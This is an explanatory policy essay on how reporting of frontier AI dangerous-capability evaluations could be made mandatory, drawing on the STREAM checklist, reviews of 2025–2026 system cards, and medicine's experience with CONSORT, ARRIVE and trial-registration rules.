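# How reporting items for AI evaluations could be made mandatory

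## What developers report about dangerous-capability tests, and what they leave out

Frontier models are the most capable AI models, or close to it, at the time of their release. The few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, test new models for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations, and their results influence whether the company releases the model and with what safeguards. The developer usually chooses the test, interprets the score and writes the public account of it. Outsiders often have little other information for judging the release decision.

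### A virology test, elicitation and the system card

Many of these evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organization SecureBio built. The model gets a problem in a laboratory protocol and a list of possible answers. The test's makers recommend a form in which the model must pick out every correct answer, but there is also an easier form in which it picks a single one.

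The choice between the easier and harder forms of the test can hide progress between models, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) show with OpenAI's o3 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. On the easier form, which OpenAI used, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's makers ran both models on the harder form, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI did state which form it had used, and the makers published their recommendation on which form to use only after o3's release. Still, a reader who saw only the two scores of 59% would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 on this test.

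Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. Testers can rewrite the prompts, allow more attempts or more computing time, supply tools such as web search, or test a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites work by the evaluation group METR in which better elicitation changed scores on certain multi-step tasks much more than a newer model version did. Without a description of the elicitation, readers cannot tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try very hard.

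Developers publish their results in a system card, a technical document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, limits and safety tests. "Model card" and "model report" mean much the same thing. Some cards are very long. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's 2026 releases, puts that release's card at more than 200 pages. But even a long card can omit the one fact a reader needs to interpret a score.

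### Reporting checklists and STREAM

Other fields have dealt with this problem with reporting checklists. Each reporting item on a checklist is one fact that a report must state. CONSORT, the checklist for randomized clinical trials, includes how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and how many patients dropped out. Many medical journals ask authors to submit a completed CONSORT checklist with the manuscript. TRIPOD is the equivalent for prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a condition. Its 2024 revision, TRIPOD+AI, covers both models that use machine learning and those that use older statistical methods.

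McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published the most detailed checklist for dangerous-capability evaluations, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in August 2025. The eight authors include researchers at METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI, an AI governance research organization. They revised their drafts after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and applies only to benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse.

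| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the developer must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat that the test bears on; scores that would rule the ability in or out; a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; answer format; who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and computing limits |
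| Model performance | 3 | Mean or maximum score; uncertainty range and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Number and qualifications of the human participants, and their scores; or the reason for having none |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusion about risk; evidence that would have overturned it; time between results and release |

Each criterion has a minimum part and a full-credit part. The minimum for uncertainty, for example, is a measure such as a 95% confidence interval. For full credit, the developer must also give the number of test runs and present the uncertainty figures in the text, a table or a labeled graph. A report earns one point if it contains the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point if it contains only the minimum, and no points otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny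 only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

STREAM gives credit only for information in the report itself, so human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper don't count. A developer may withhold a sensitive detail without penalty if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for it in the report. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a poor test can get full marks if its description is honest and complete.

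Five sample items, all close to STREAM criteria, give an idea of how much a bare score leaves open:

1. the model version tested, and whether its safeguards were on;
2. the number of attempts per question, and the scoring rule;
3. the tools, prompts and other help that the model had;
4. the number of questions, and the uncertainty range;
5. the human comparison score, and the result that would have changed the release decision.

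Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 60% on a virology test. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 46% to 74% if the test had 50 questions, and about 56% to 64% if it had 500. The result is alarming if human experts score 40%, and much less so if they score 90%. Itemized disclosure means listing each required fact separately, so readers can see when one is left out, such as the number of questions or the experts' score. The same omission is easy to miss in 200 pages of prose.

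### Three system cards from 2025

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues scored three system cards against STREAM: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the scores describe the developers' habits rather than their compliance with a known standard. Two analysts independently applied the criteria to most of the tests, but only one assessed Gemini's card at this stage. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams for comment. The authors had also helped to write STREAM, and acknowledge that other readers could reasonably score some criteria differently.

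Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for grading by people or by a model, and those for tests with or without a human comparison. This appears to be why the study counts 23 criteria in all. Eight of these were met in full by at least one developer for at least one test, eight more were met only in part, and seven were not met by any developer for any test. None of the cards had a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

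Reporting was worse for any single test. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, at least in part, for a test on laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. These companies' model cards were among the most detailed of their time. Reed and colleagues left out some other companies because they had published no card for their flagship model, or had written too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison.

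All three developers had used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Only Google gave labeled confidence intervals for its result, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human score. Comparable disclosure requires developers to use the same definitions, units and test versions so that readers can compare results. The companies did not achieve this even though they had chosen nearly the same test. Each left out information that a competitor had been able to publish, which suggests that the omissions were a choice.

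An omission of this kind can change the impression a card gives. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and its chart showed a moderate improvement. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts to the same chart, which then showed Gemini ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of those comparisons favors the model, because the experts had taken the harder form of the virology test. Even so, readers will think differently about a model's risks if they learn that it matches human experts than if they learn only that it beats earlier models.

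### Practice in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a STREAM score for a 2026 system card. The closest substitute is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and outside experts graded the companies on it. The highest grade for risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability evaluations, was a C+, given to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts weighed the evidence as they saw fit, so the grades are much coarser than a STREAM score and less useful here than the tables of evidence behind them.

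Developers' reports suggest that the leading companies have made real progress in describing their dangerous-capability tests. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported the number of questions in several biology tests (350 in a virology test, 108 in one on laboratory protocols) and, for some of them, scores from experts with doctorates. Anthropic described the tools that Claude Opus 4.7 had and its use of helpful-only versions. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro referred readers to a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for more detail on the evaluations, and that detail would earn no credit under STREAM's single-document rule. For DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the entry under elicitation is "Not Mentioned".

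Even the leaders' figures are hard to compare. A common measure in tests of hacking ability is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reported pass@1 on a public set of hacking challenges, Meta reported a range from pass@1 to pass@30 on the same set, and OpenAI reported pass@12 on its own challenges. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 10%, this chance is 10% for one attempt, 72% for twelve and 96% for thirty. Each company disclosed its number of attempts, as the second sample item requires, but the scores still cannot be compared directly.

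Other reviews from 2026 reached similar conclusions. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results because these depend on Anthropic's internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. It found that similar practices were common in the OpenAI and Google cards it examined. It also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination (test material in the model's training data), which the company could do because the disclosure was voluntary.

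The problem extends well beyond dangerous capabilities. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 public results for 5,816 models, most of them on ordinary benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The outside parties' entries contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' entries contained none. Some of the missing settings may reflect how the data got into the repositories and leaderboards the study drew on, since a setting can appear in a system card and never reach a database, but this less easily explains the gap between developers and outside parties.

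### Why developers leave items out

Developers leave gaps partly because they write system cards on tight release schedules, and recruiting experts for a human comparison takes time and money. But these constraints explain only some of the gaps. A developer that has run a test already knows how many questions it had, for example. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own checklist, they found that many criteria took only a few sentences to address.

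Secrecy and hazard are better reasons for leaving details out, though they apply to fewer items. Elicitation methods can be commercially valuable, and a full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same. Sample questions can leak into training data and spoil the test. Sometimes developers don't have the details themselves. SecureBio, for example, gives companies only summary scores so that they cannot tune a model to particular tasks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, warns that detailed reports carry a greater risk of exposing vulnerabilities and proprietary information. STREAM proposes showing the details to an independent party that vouches for them. This resolves much of the problem, provided that such a party exists and the developer agrees to give it access.

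Developers also want to look safe, which can affect what they test and report. If a company tests a model only with its safeguards on, its report will understate how dangerous the model would be in the hands of an attacker who got past them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes possible pressure to leave a near-miss out of a public summary on the grounds that it did no harm, even when it revealed an important weakness. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* looks at AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It reports that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, while their developers disclosed much more about what the agents could do.

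These motives are hard to prove in a given case, and for most of the five sample items it hardly matters which one applies. The model version, the number of questions and the number of attempts are easy to state and reveal little to an attacker. Developers leave them out because they can, since STREAM is not binding and the laws and codes that now require some form of safety report do not necessarily require these facts. Making an item compulsory takes a route, meaning a body with a power it can use. The body could be a journal that can reject a paper, a government institute that can set terms for its testing, a legislature, or a regulator such as the European Commission. Which of these could require each item in a form that lets a reader compare two developers?

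## How to write a reporting item that a rule can enforce

A checklist item such as "describe the elicitation" helps a developer that wants to be clear. It does little about a developer that doesn't, because almost any sentence about elicitation will satisfy it. A journal editor, regulator or court needs wording under which two people who read the same report would agree on whether the developer had complied. They also need to know who owed the information and when. This gives the drafter six questions to answer:

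1. Who must report?
2. What event triggers the duty?
3. What exact fact must the report state?
4. Who receives it: the public, a regulator or both?
5. Who checks it?
6. What follows an omission?

### Answering the six questions

Most proposals put the duty on large developers and exempt small ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025), Anthropic suggested in July 2025 that transparency rules apply only to companies above thresholds for computing power and annual revenue, such as $100 million in revenue. Outside firms run some of the tests, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend that these firms fill in the parts of the report they know best. But a rule still needs to make one party responsible for the whole report, and the obvious choice is the company that releases the model.

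The release of a new model is the natural trigger for a report, but it can miss internal use and later changes. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, 2026. By then, the company had put special safeguards on its own staff's use of the model because of the model's hacking ability. Over the next four weeks, OpenAI corrected some health scores, updated several alignment tests, and added appendices on two more models and a new product. A duty triggered only by "release of a new model" would not cover the internal use, and lawyers could dispute whether it covered the corrections. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a broader set of triggers that includes a major jump in capability, after which the report should be correspondingly thorough.

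STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a useful model for choosing the fact an item asks about. They asked whether the report states that someone independent reviewed the answer key, and avoided prompts like "Does it describe how the test was developed?" They also had five people score two real model reports with a late draft of STREAM, then reworded the criteria in response to the scorers' feedback. Such a test is small enough for any rulemaker to run.

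A checker needs records to compare the report with. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union for outside evaluators, recommends keeping full logs of each test, along with the model version, code version and all relevant settings. If a rule requires the report but not the records, the checker has to rely on the developer's account.

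An omission could lead to a rejected paper, an order to correct the report or a fine. The rule should at least define a blank field as a breach. Reuel and colleagues treat "every absent field as a claim not made" in their public database of evaluations, which makes the gap visible, but the developer faces no penalty for it.

### Binding, itemized and comparable

A rule can be binding without listing the specific items to report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise that its evaluations are "documented in a consistent fashion", covering the capability, the method and the results. If a legislature copied this promise into a statute and attached a large fine, the promise would become binding. But the developer could still satisfy it with a paragraph on each test, and would decide whether "method" included the number of attempts.

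An itemized rule would include a separate field for the number of attempts. But as the pass@k scores for hacking tests showed, developers can all state how many attempts they allowed and still publish figures that readers can't compare. The rule must therefore also set a common unit, for example by requiring every developer to report the score for a single attempt.

The findings at the start of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", according to the text reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026). But findings only explain why a legislature acted. Developers have to obey the duties that follow them, which can be much looser.

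### The five sample items, vague and exact

| Item | Vague form | Exact form |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model version and safeguards | Describe the model evaluated. | For each result, identify the version tested, say whether it is identical to the released version, and list the safeguards that were on. |
| 2. Attempts and scoring rule | Report results using suitable metrics. | Give the number of attempts per question, the rule for combining them and the treatment of refusals. Always include the average single-attempt score. |
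| 3. Tools, prompts and other help | Describe the elicitation methods. | List every tool, the limits on time and computing, and the settings for memory and reasoning effort. File the full prompts. |
| 4. Number of questions and uncertainty | Discuss uncertainty where appropriate. | Give the number of questions used, the number in the full test and how you chose among them. Give a 95% range and the method behind it. |
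| 5. Human score and decisive result | Explain how the results informed the release decision. | Give the number, qualifications and score of the people who took the same test. State the result, fixed before testing, that would have changed the release decision, or state that there was none. |

The vague form of item 1 would let a developer name only the model, so readers might not know which configuration a score belongs to. For example, Anthropic released one model in 2026 as both Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, which is for a few trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted.

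Item 2 covers refusals because they can change a score a great deal. On TroubleshootingBench, a test of practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after adjusting for refusals. If OpenAI made this adjustment by dropping the refused questions, as SecureBio did in the same card, Astra refused nearly a quarter of the test's questions. A developer required only to use "suitable metrics" could lawfully publish the lower figure alone.

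It could also leave out the number of attempts. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, without explaining the scoring. According to the system card, the model got five attempts at each of 41 flaws and earned full credit for a flaw if any attempt let it run code of its choice on the target. OpenAI also disclosed that it had changed the scoring since its previous card, which slightly raised the results. The vague item would not require OpenAI to disclose either the number of attempts or the change in scoring.

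For item 3, the best recent example comes from a test of puzzle games rather than of dangerous capabilities. A harness is the software around a model that determines its tools and what it remembers between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. ARC Prize, which makes the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. With the standard harness and reasoning effort set to low, it scored only 17.5%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public version of the test when the company turned on two settings. In all of these cases, the statement "We used standard prompting and tools" might satisfy the vague item.

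The words "where appropriate" make item 4 hard to enforce, because they let the developer decide that no uncertainty range was needed. They also let the developer run only part of a test without saying how it picked the questions.

Item 5 is the hardest to draft. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had 12 experts with doctorates take the test and used the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% as an "indicative threshold". Another company could use the average expert score, so the rule should specify the statistic. Astra scored above the threshold, and OpenAI released it anyway, with safeguards. A score above the threshold is a sign that a capability may be present. To meet item 5, a company must also state what result would have led it to delay the release, restrict access or add protections, so a statement such as "The results informed our decision" would not be enough.

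### A worked example

Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models, each with a 20% chance of answering any of 100 questions correctly on one attempt. Developer A allows one attempt per question and truthfully reports 20%. Developer B allows ten attempts, counts a question as solved if any of them is right, and truthfully reports about 89% (1 − 0.8^10, by the formula for pass@k).

Uncertainty ranges make the confusion worse. A's standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 12% to 28%. The Wilson method, which behaves better with small samples, gives 13% to 29%. This method also reproduces the range of 74% to 89% that *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives for 83 correct answers out of 100. For B's 89 correct answers, the Wilson range is 81% to 94%. The two ranges are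 far apart, so a reader who had only item 4 would confidently and wrongly conclude that B's model was better.

Item 2 removes the confusion only because its exact form requires the single-attempt score. If B disclosed just the number of attempts, readers would know not to compare 89% with 20%, but they couldn't convert one figure into the other. The conversion formula assumes that attempts are independent and questions are equally hard, which is rarely true of real tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who had tested 14 models, points out that two models with the same accuracy can fail very differently: one on the same tasks every time, the other on different tasks in each run. A model that always solves the same 20 questions and never solves the rest would score 20% with one attempt or ten. Leaving sampling error aside,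 A's 20% is therefore compatible with any best-of-ten score from 20% to 89%, and B's 89% with any single-attempt score in the same range.

Once both developers report 20% for a single attempt, items 1 and 3 help readers judge whether the match is real. They would show, for example, whether B tested its model with safeguards off and A did not, or whether only one model could search the web.

Reporting a model's best result from ten attempts can still be legitimate. McCaslin and colleagues note that even one dangerous answer can matter, so the best result may deserve extra weight. Someone attacking a computer can usually see whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols may not know which one is right. A sensible rule would require every developer to report a single-attempt score, plus a score for some larger number of attempts that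 is the same for all.

Comparability has a limit, though. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring models the same way, but it does not extend this to prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. ARC Prize publishes two clearly labelled results, one from a harness common to all models and one from a harness that uses the developer's own features. A rule could require both for item 3. The second result is probably more important for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker will use whatever works best.

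### Who should see each item

Some facts could help an attacker, so the drafter has to choose an audience for each item. The most detailed scheme is in the *Issue Brief* on biological safety evaluations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers. It sorts information into three tiers. The first is public. The second is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers. The third is private, for the developer and, where appropriate, the relevant government agencies.

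Even the industry's own brief puts most of the five sample items in its first tier, which is public. That tier includes the models tested, the method of analysis, the human comparison score, the study's limitations (including its statistical power), and general risk levels before and after safeguards. Item 3 is the exception, because the brief puts details of "model enhancements", such as added tools or extra training, in the second tier. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted these details to be public but that there was not enough consensus. As a compromise, it suggests publishing general principles or the number of hours spent. A rule could therefore make the list of tools and limits public and send the full prompts to a regulator.

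The Forum has no category for the threshold, the result that would have changed a release decision. The threshold might fall under its second tier, which includes detailed interpretation of risk. But a threshold is usually a single number and gives an attacker very little help. OpenAI published its indicative thresholds for Astra's biology tests, so keeping thresholds secret is hard to justify.

A bigger problem is that the Forum lets the tier depend on the result. If a model crosses a capability threshold, researchers may choose to publish only the overall risk level and keep most potentially harmful information private. This is reasonable when the details would reveal a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed. But the public could then learn least about the most dangerous models, and the companies would decide when. The Canadian post also proposes different levels of detail for the public,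 trusted bodies and developers, so tiers are not just an industry idea. But ISED recommends maximum transparency by default, while the Frontier Model Forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe.

A binding rule can keep the tiers but take the final decision on withholding away from the developer. The public report would mark the field as withheld, and the regulator would receive the full answer and could order publication if the reason for withholding it was weak. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that outside evaluators could say whether a redaction is material to their conclusions, which would help readers who cannot see the redacted text. Withholding can also be temporary. For sensitive facts about models that companies use internally, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests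 telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay.

### Would fixed items go stale?

The main objection to exact items is that AI changes too quickly for them. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* opposed rigid government standards because "evaluation methods become outdated within months". But in earlier comments to the US government, Anthropic (2023) recommended requiring companies to disclose evaluation methods and results, though not necessarily to the public. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much detail a rule should specify.

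Anthropic is right that tests age quickly. For Astra, OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests because models had become too good at them, dropped two biology tests, and said it was considering dropping TroubleshootingBench. A law that named any of these tests would already look dated. The five sample items avoid this problem because they don't name a test. Readers will need the number of attempts and the model version whichever tests are used.

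Some wording does become outdated as tests change, however. In OpenAI's newer biology tests, the model predicts laboratory measurements and is scored by correlation or by how much probability it gave to the mutations that actually appeared. For such a test, "the number of predictions scored, and the formula" would be better wording than "number of questions". Several of the tests' thresholds came partly from a survey of 14 experts rather than from people taking the test, so there may be no human score to report.

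To keep the items from becoming outdated, the rule can require developers to follow the current version of the list, which a named body updates on a schedule. McCaslin and colleagues called their list "version 1" for this reason. When the version changes, developers could report under both lists for one release so that readers can connect old results to new ones. The body could borrow definitions from existing guidance, such as the draft that NIST released in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. That guidance is voluntary, but a rule can make its definitions compulsory. The drawback is that somebody must have the legal power to update the list, and the companies will lobby whoever has it.

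"Report or explain" deals with facts that don't exist by letting a developer either fill in the field or say why it can't. STREAM already allows this for human comparisons. A stock excuse could end up in every report, so the rule should accept only a few reasons: the test has no such feature, the developer didn't do the work, or it has filed the answer confidentially with the regulator. Not having done the work is a reasonable explanation for a missing human comparison, but not for a missing number of questions.

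The other complaint is box-ticking. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation. AI as Normal Technology's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* announced a 32-item checklist for science that uses machine learning, but said a checklist was "far from enough" to fix the field's problems. As with STREAM, a poor test could still get a perfect report, but readers would be more likely to notice that the test was poor, especially if the report included the human score. Vague items are also easier than exact ones to satisfy with empty text. Medicine has the most evidence on whether compulsory checklists improve reporting.

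A small core limits the damage from both problems because five items are easier to check and update than STREAM's 28. Companies might treat the core as a maximum and stop volunteering anything else. That risk seems worth taking so that every report contains the core facts, and a later version of the list can add more items.

With all six questions answered, a draft of item 2 might read as follows. The periods are only examples.

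> On the day it releases or substantially changes a model, a developer above the threshold shall publish, for each dangerous-capability evaluation, the number of attempts per question, the rule for combining attempts, the treatment of refusals and the average single-attempt score. It shall file the same facts with the regulator and keep the test logs for five years. The regulator may inspect the logs. A blank field counts as an omission. A developer that does not correct an omission within 14 days of notice shall pay a penalty for each further day.

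## What happened when medicine made reporting items compulsory

Medical editors and regulators have tried for about thirty years to make researchers report the same facts about every study. They have recommended a checklist, asked authors to fill one in, refused to publish trials missing from a public registry, and threatened to fine companies that withhold results. Only one of these efforts was a randomized experiment, and the rules differed in several ways at once, so the evidence can't show the exact effect of any one feature. But the outcomes differed enough to be useful to anyone drafting a rule for AI.

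### Journals endorse CONSORT

CONSORT, the checklist for randomized trials, first appeared in 1996, and by 2012 more than 600 journals had endorsed it. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarized a Cochrane review of the checklist's effect. The review pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It mainly compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, on 27 measures: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about blinding, and a total score.

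Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of the 27 measures. Five of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level, and chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. One of the five was the total score, which was about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher in the endorsing journals. The table lists the other four, along with the two items that showed no benefit. A ratio of 1.81 means that trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to report the item adequately.

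| CONSORT item | Ratio, endorsing to non-endorsing journals | 99% range |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers hid upcoming treatment assignments from the staff enrolling patients | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 |
| How they chose the sample size | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
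| Who could take part | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.62 |

Reporting improved most for technical details that authors can easily forget or prefer not to discuss. Authors probably describe the treatments with or without a checklist. If AI reporting follows the same pattern, a checklist would improve the reporting of the number of attempts or the uncertainty range more than the reporting of the test's name.

These results come from observational studies, so endorsement may not be the cause. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors or attract more experienced authors. Many of the evaluations also had low or unclear validity. Four of the five authors had ties to the CONSORT group, and three of them sat on its executive.

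Endorsement was also a very mild form of pressure. A journal counted as an endorser if it published a supportive editorial, recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors, or required a completed checklist. Turner and colleagues couldn't establish whether editors checked papers against the list, and they concluded that endorsement had been a weak intervention and that reporting remained inadequate. According to a later paper, *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported in published papers?*, dozens of journals have since begun requiring a completed checklist, but the known gains from endorsement are still "modest".

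### A journal asks for a completed checklist

ARRIVE is a reporting checklist for research on live animals. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether asking authors to complete the checklist improved their papers. The trial took place at PLOS ONE, which published around 32,000 research articles a year when the trial began.

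Between March and June 2015, the researchers randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts into two groups. In one group of 845, authors got an email saying that their paper could not advance until they returned a checklist showing the page on which each item appeared. The other 844 manuscripts went through the usual process. Authors, academic editors and peer reviewers did not know that a trial was under way. PLOS ONE eventually accepted 672 of the papers. Two trained assessors, who did not know which group a paper was in, scored each accepted paper on 38 items.

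No paper in either group satisfied the whole checklist, though this means little on its own because PLOS ONE's staff had expected almost nobody to meet all 38 items. The median paper met only 39.5% of the relevant items in the checklist group, against 36.8% in the control group. Only the item on the animals' living conditions improved significantly, with the share of papers describing them rising from 52% to 74%. This item may have been easier to satisfy because it lists specific details, such as temperature, food and the cycle of light and dark.

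Some other items may have improved a little. The share of papers explaining how the authors chose the number of animals rose from 3.5% to 7.5%, but this was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers had planned for enough papers to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a given item, so they could have missed smaller gains. They would almost certainly have detected a general improvement large enough to justify the extra work for a journal. The request raised the median time papers spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

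The checklist was not compulsory, although the email made it sound so. If authors ignored two requests, the journal let their paper through, and 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group never had a completed checklist. Nobody compared the other checklists with the papers, so an author could write "page 6" beside an item that page 6 did not mention and face no consequences. The trial is therefore good evidence against unchecked forms, but it did not test what happens when a journal returns incomplete papers.

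Some evidence suggests that a form works better when someone checks it. Hair and colleagues cite two studies that found better reporting after the Nature journals introduced a compulsory checklist with substantial involvement by editors. Those studies compared papers from before and after the change, so other changes at the journals could explain part of the improvement. Hair and colleagues also cite a randomized trial at another journal, in which applying reporting guidelines during peer review improved the final manuscripts.

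The ARRIVE trial also shows that some items are hard to check however strict the editor is. It measured agreement between assessors with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.90 for whether a paper's title named the species, but -0.03 for whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. If an editor rejected a paper over the unit of analysis, another editor could easily have decided differently. Hair and colleagues recommend shorter checklists, with items on which assessors agree.

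### Editors refuse unregistered trials

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which includes leading medical journals, set a much stricter condition in September 2004. Its member journals would publish a trial only if the researchers had entered it in a public registry. Trials that started enrolling patients from July 1, 2005 had to register before the first patient joined, and trials already under way had until September 13 to register. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, a registry had to be free to search, run by a nonprofit organization, and designed to collect a minimum set of facts. At first, only the US National Library of Medicine's ClinicalTrials.gov met these criteria.

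The editors wanted to stop researchers and companies from burying trials with disappointing results. Once a trial is in a registry, outsiders know it exists and can ask what happened to it. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials and Selective Outcome Reporting?* lists the minimum facts to register, including the hypothesis, the target number of participants and the primary outcome, which is the main result the trial will measure. Researchers who name the primary outcome in advance can't quietly replace it with one that turned out better. The fifth sample item serves a similar purpose by having AI developers report a decisive result chosen before testing.

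The number of registered trials rose 73% in five months, from 13,153 in May 2005 to 22,714 in October, according to Deborah Zarin and colleagues at ClinicalTrials.gov. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a study of a Japanese registry, found a peak at the same time and considered the editors' announcement the most important cause. This is convincing because registrations peaked in two countries around a deadline the editors had set a year earlier. According to Bhatt's *Registration of clinical trials* (2008), drug companies and researchers at first resisted registration as a burden and a threat to competition. They later complied in large numbers.

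Part of the jump came from a backlog, because the September deadline applied to every ongoing trial at once. In the Japanese registry, new registrations then stayed below 40 a month until the middle of 2008, even though registration became a condition for applying for certain Japanese government research grants in April 2007. The five-month rise therefore overstates how much the rule increased registrations in a normal month.

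Registering a trial is also a much smaller task than reporting its results. The researcher describes a plan, and an editor can confirm that the entry exists by looking up its number. The quality of the entry is harder to judge, a problem the editors anticipated. According to *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, they announced that a registration would be inadequate if it had "missing fields or fields that contain uninformative terminology".

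Journal editors could not demand results from a company that was willing to leave a trial unpublished. Registration would reveal that the trial existed, but it took a law to make the company report the results.

### A statute requires results in fixed fields

Section 801 of the US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the results themselves. It answers all six of the questions that a drafter of an AI rule faces:

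- **Who must report:** the trial's sponsor, meaning the organization that started and controls it, unless the sponsor hands the duty to the lead researcher.
- **Trigger:** the date on which researchers collect the last data for the primary outcome. The results are generally due within one year.
- **Facts:** results in a set of standard tables.
- **Audience:** the public, through ClinicalTrials.gov.
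- **Checker:** the National Library of Medicine, which reviews submissions for quality, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law.
- **Consequence:** a public notice and then a fine, with the possibility of lost grants or prosecution.

The law covers most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the FDA regulates and have a connection to the United States. It excludes the earliest drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices. Most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside the law, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

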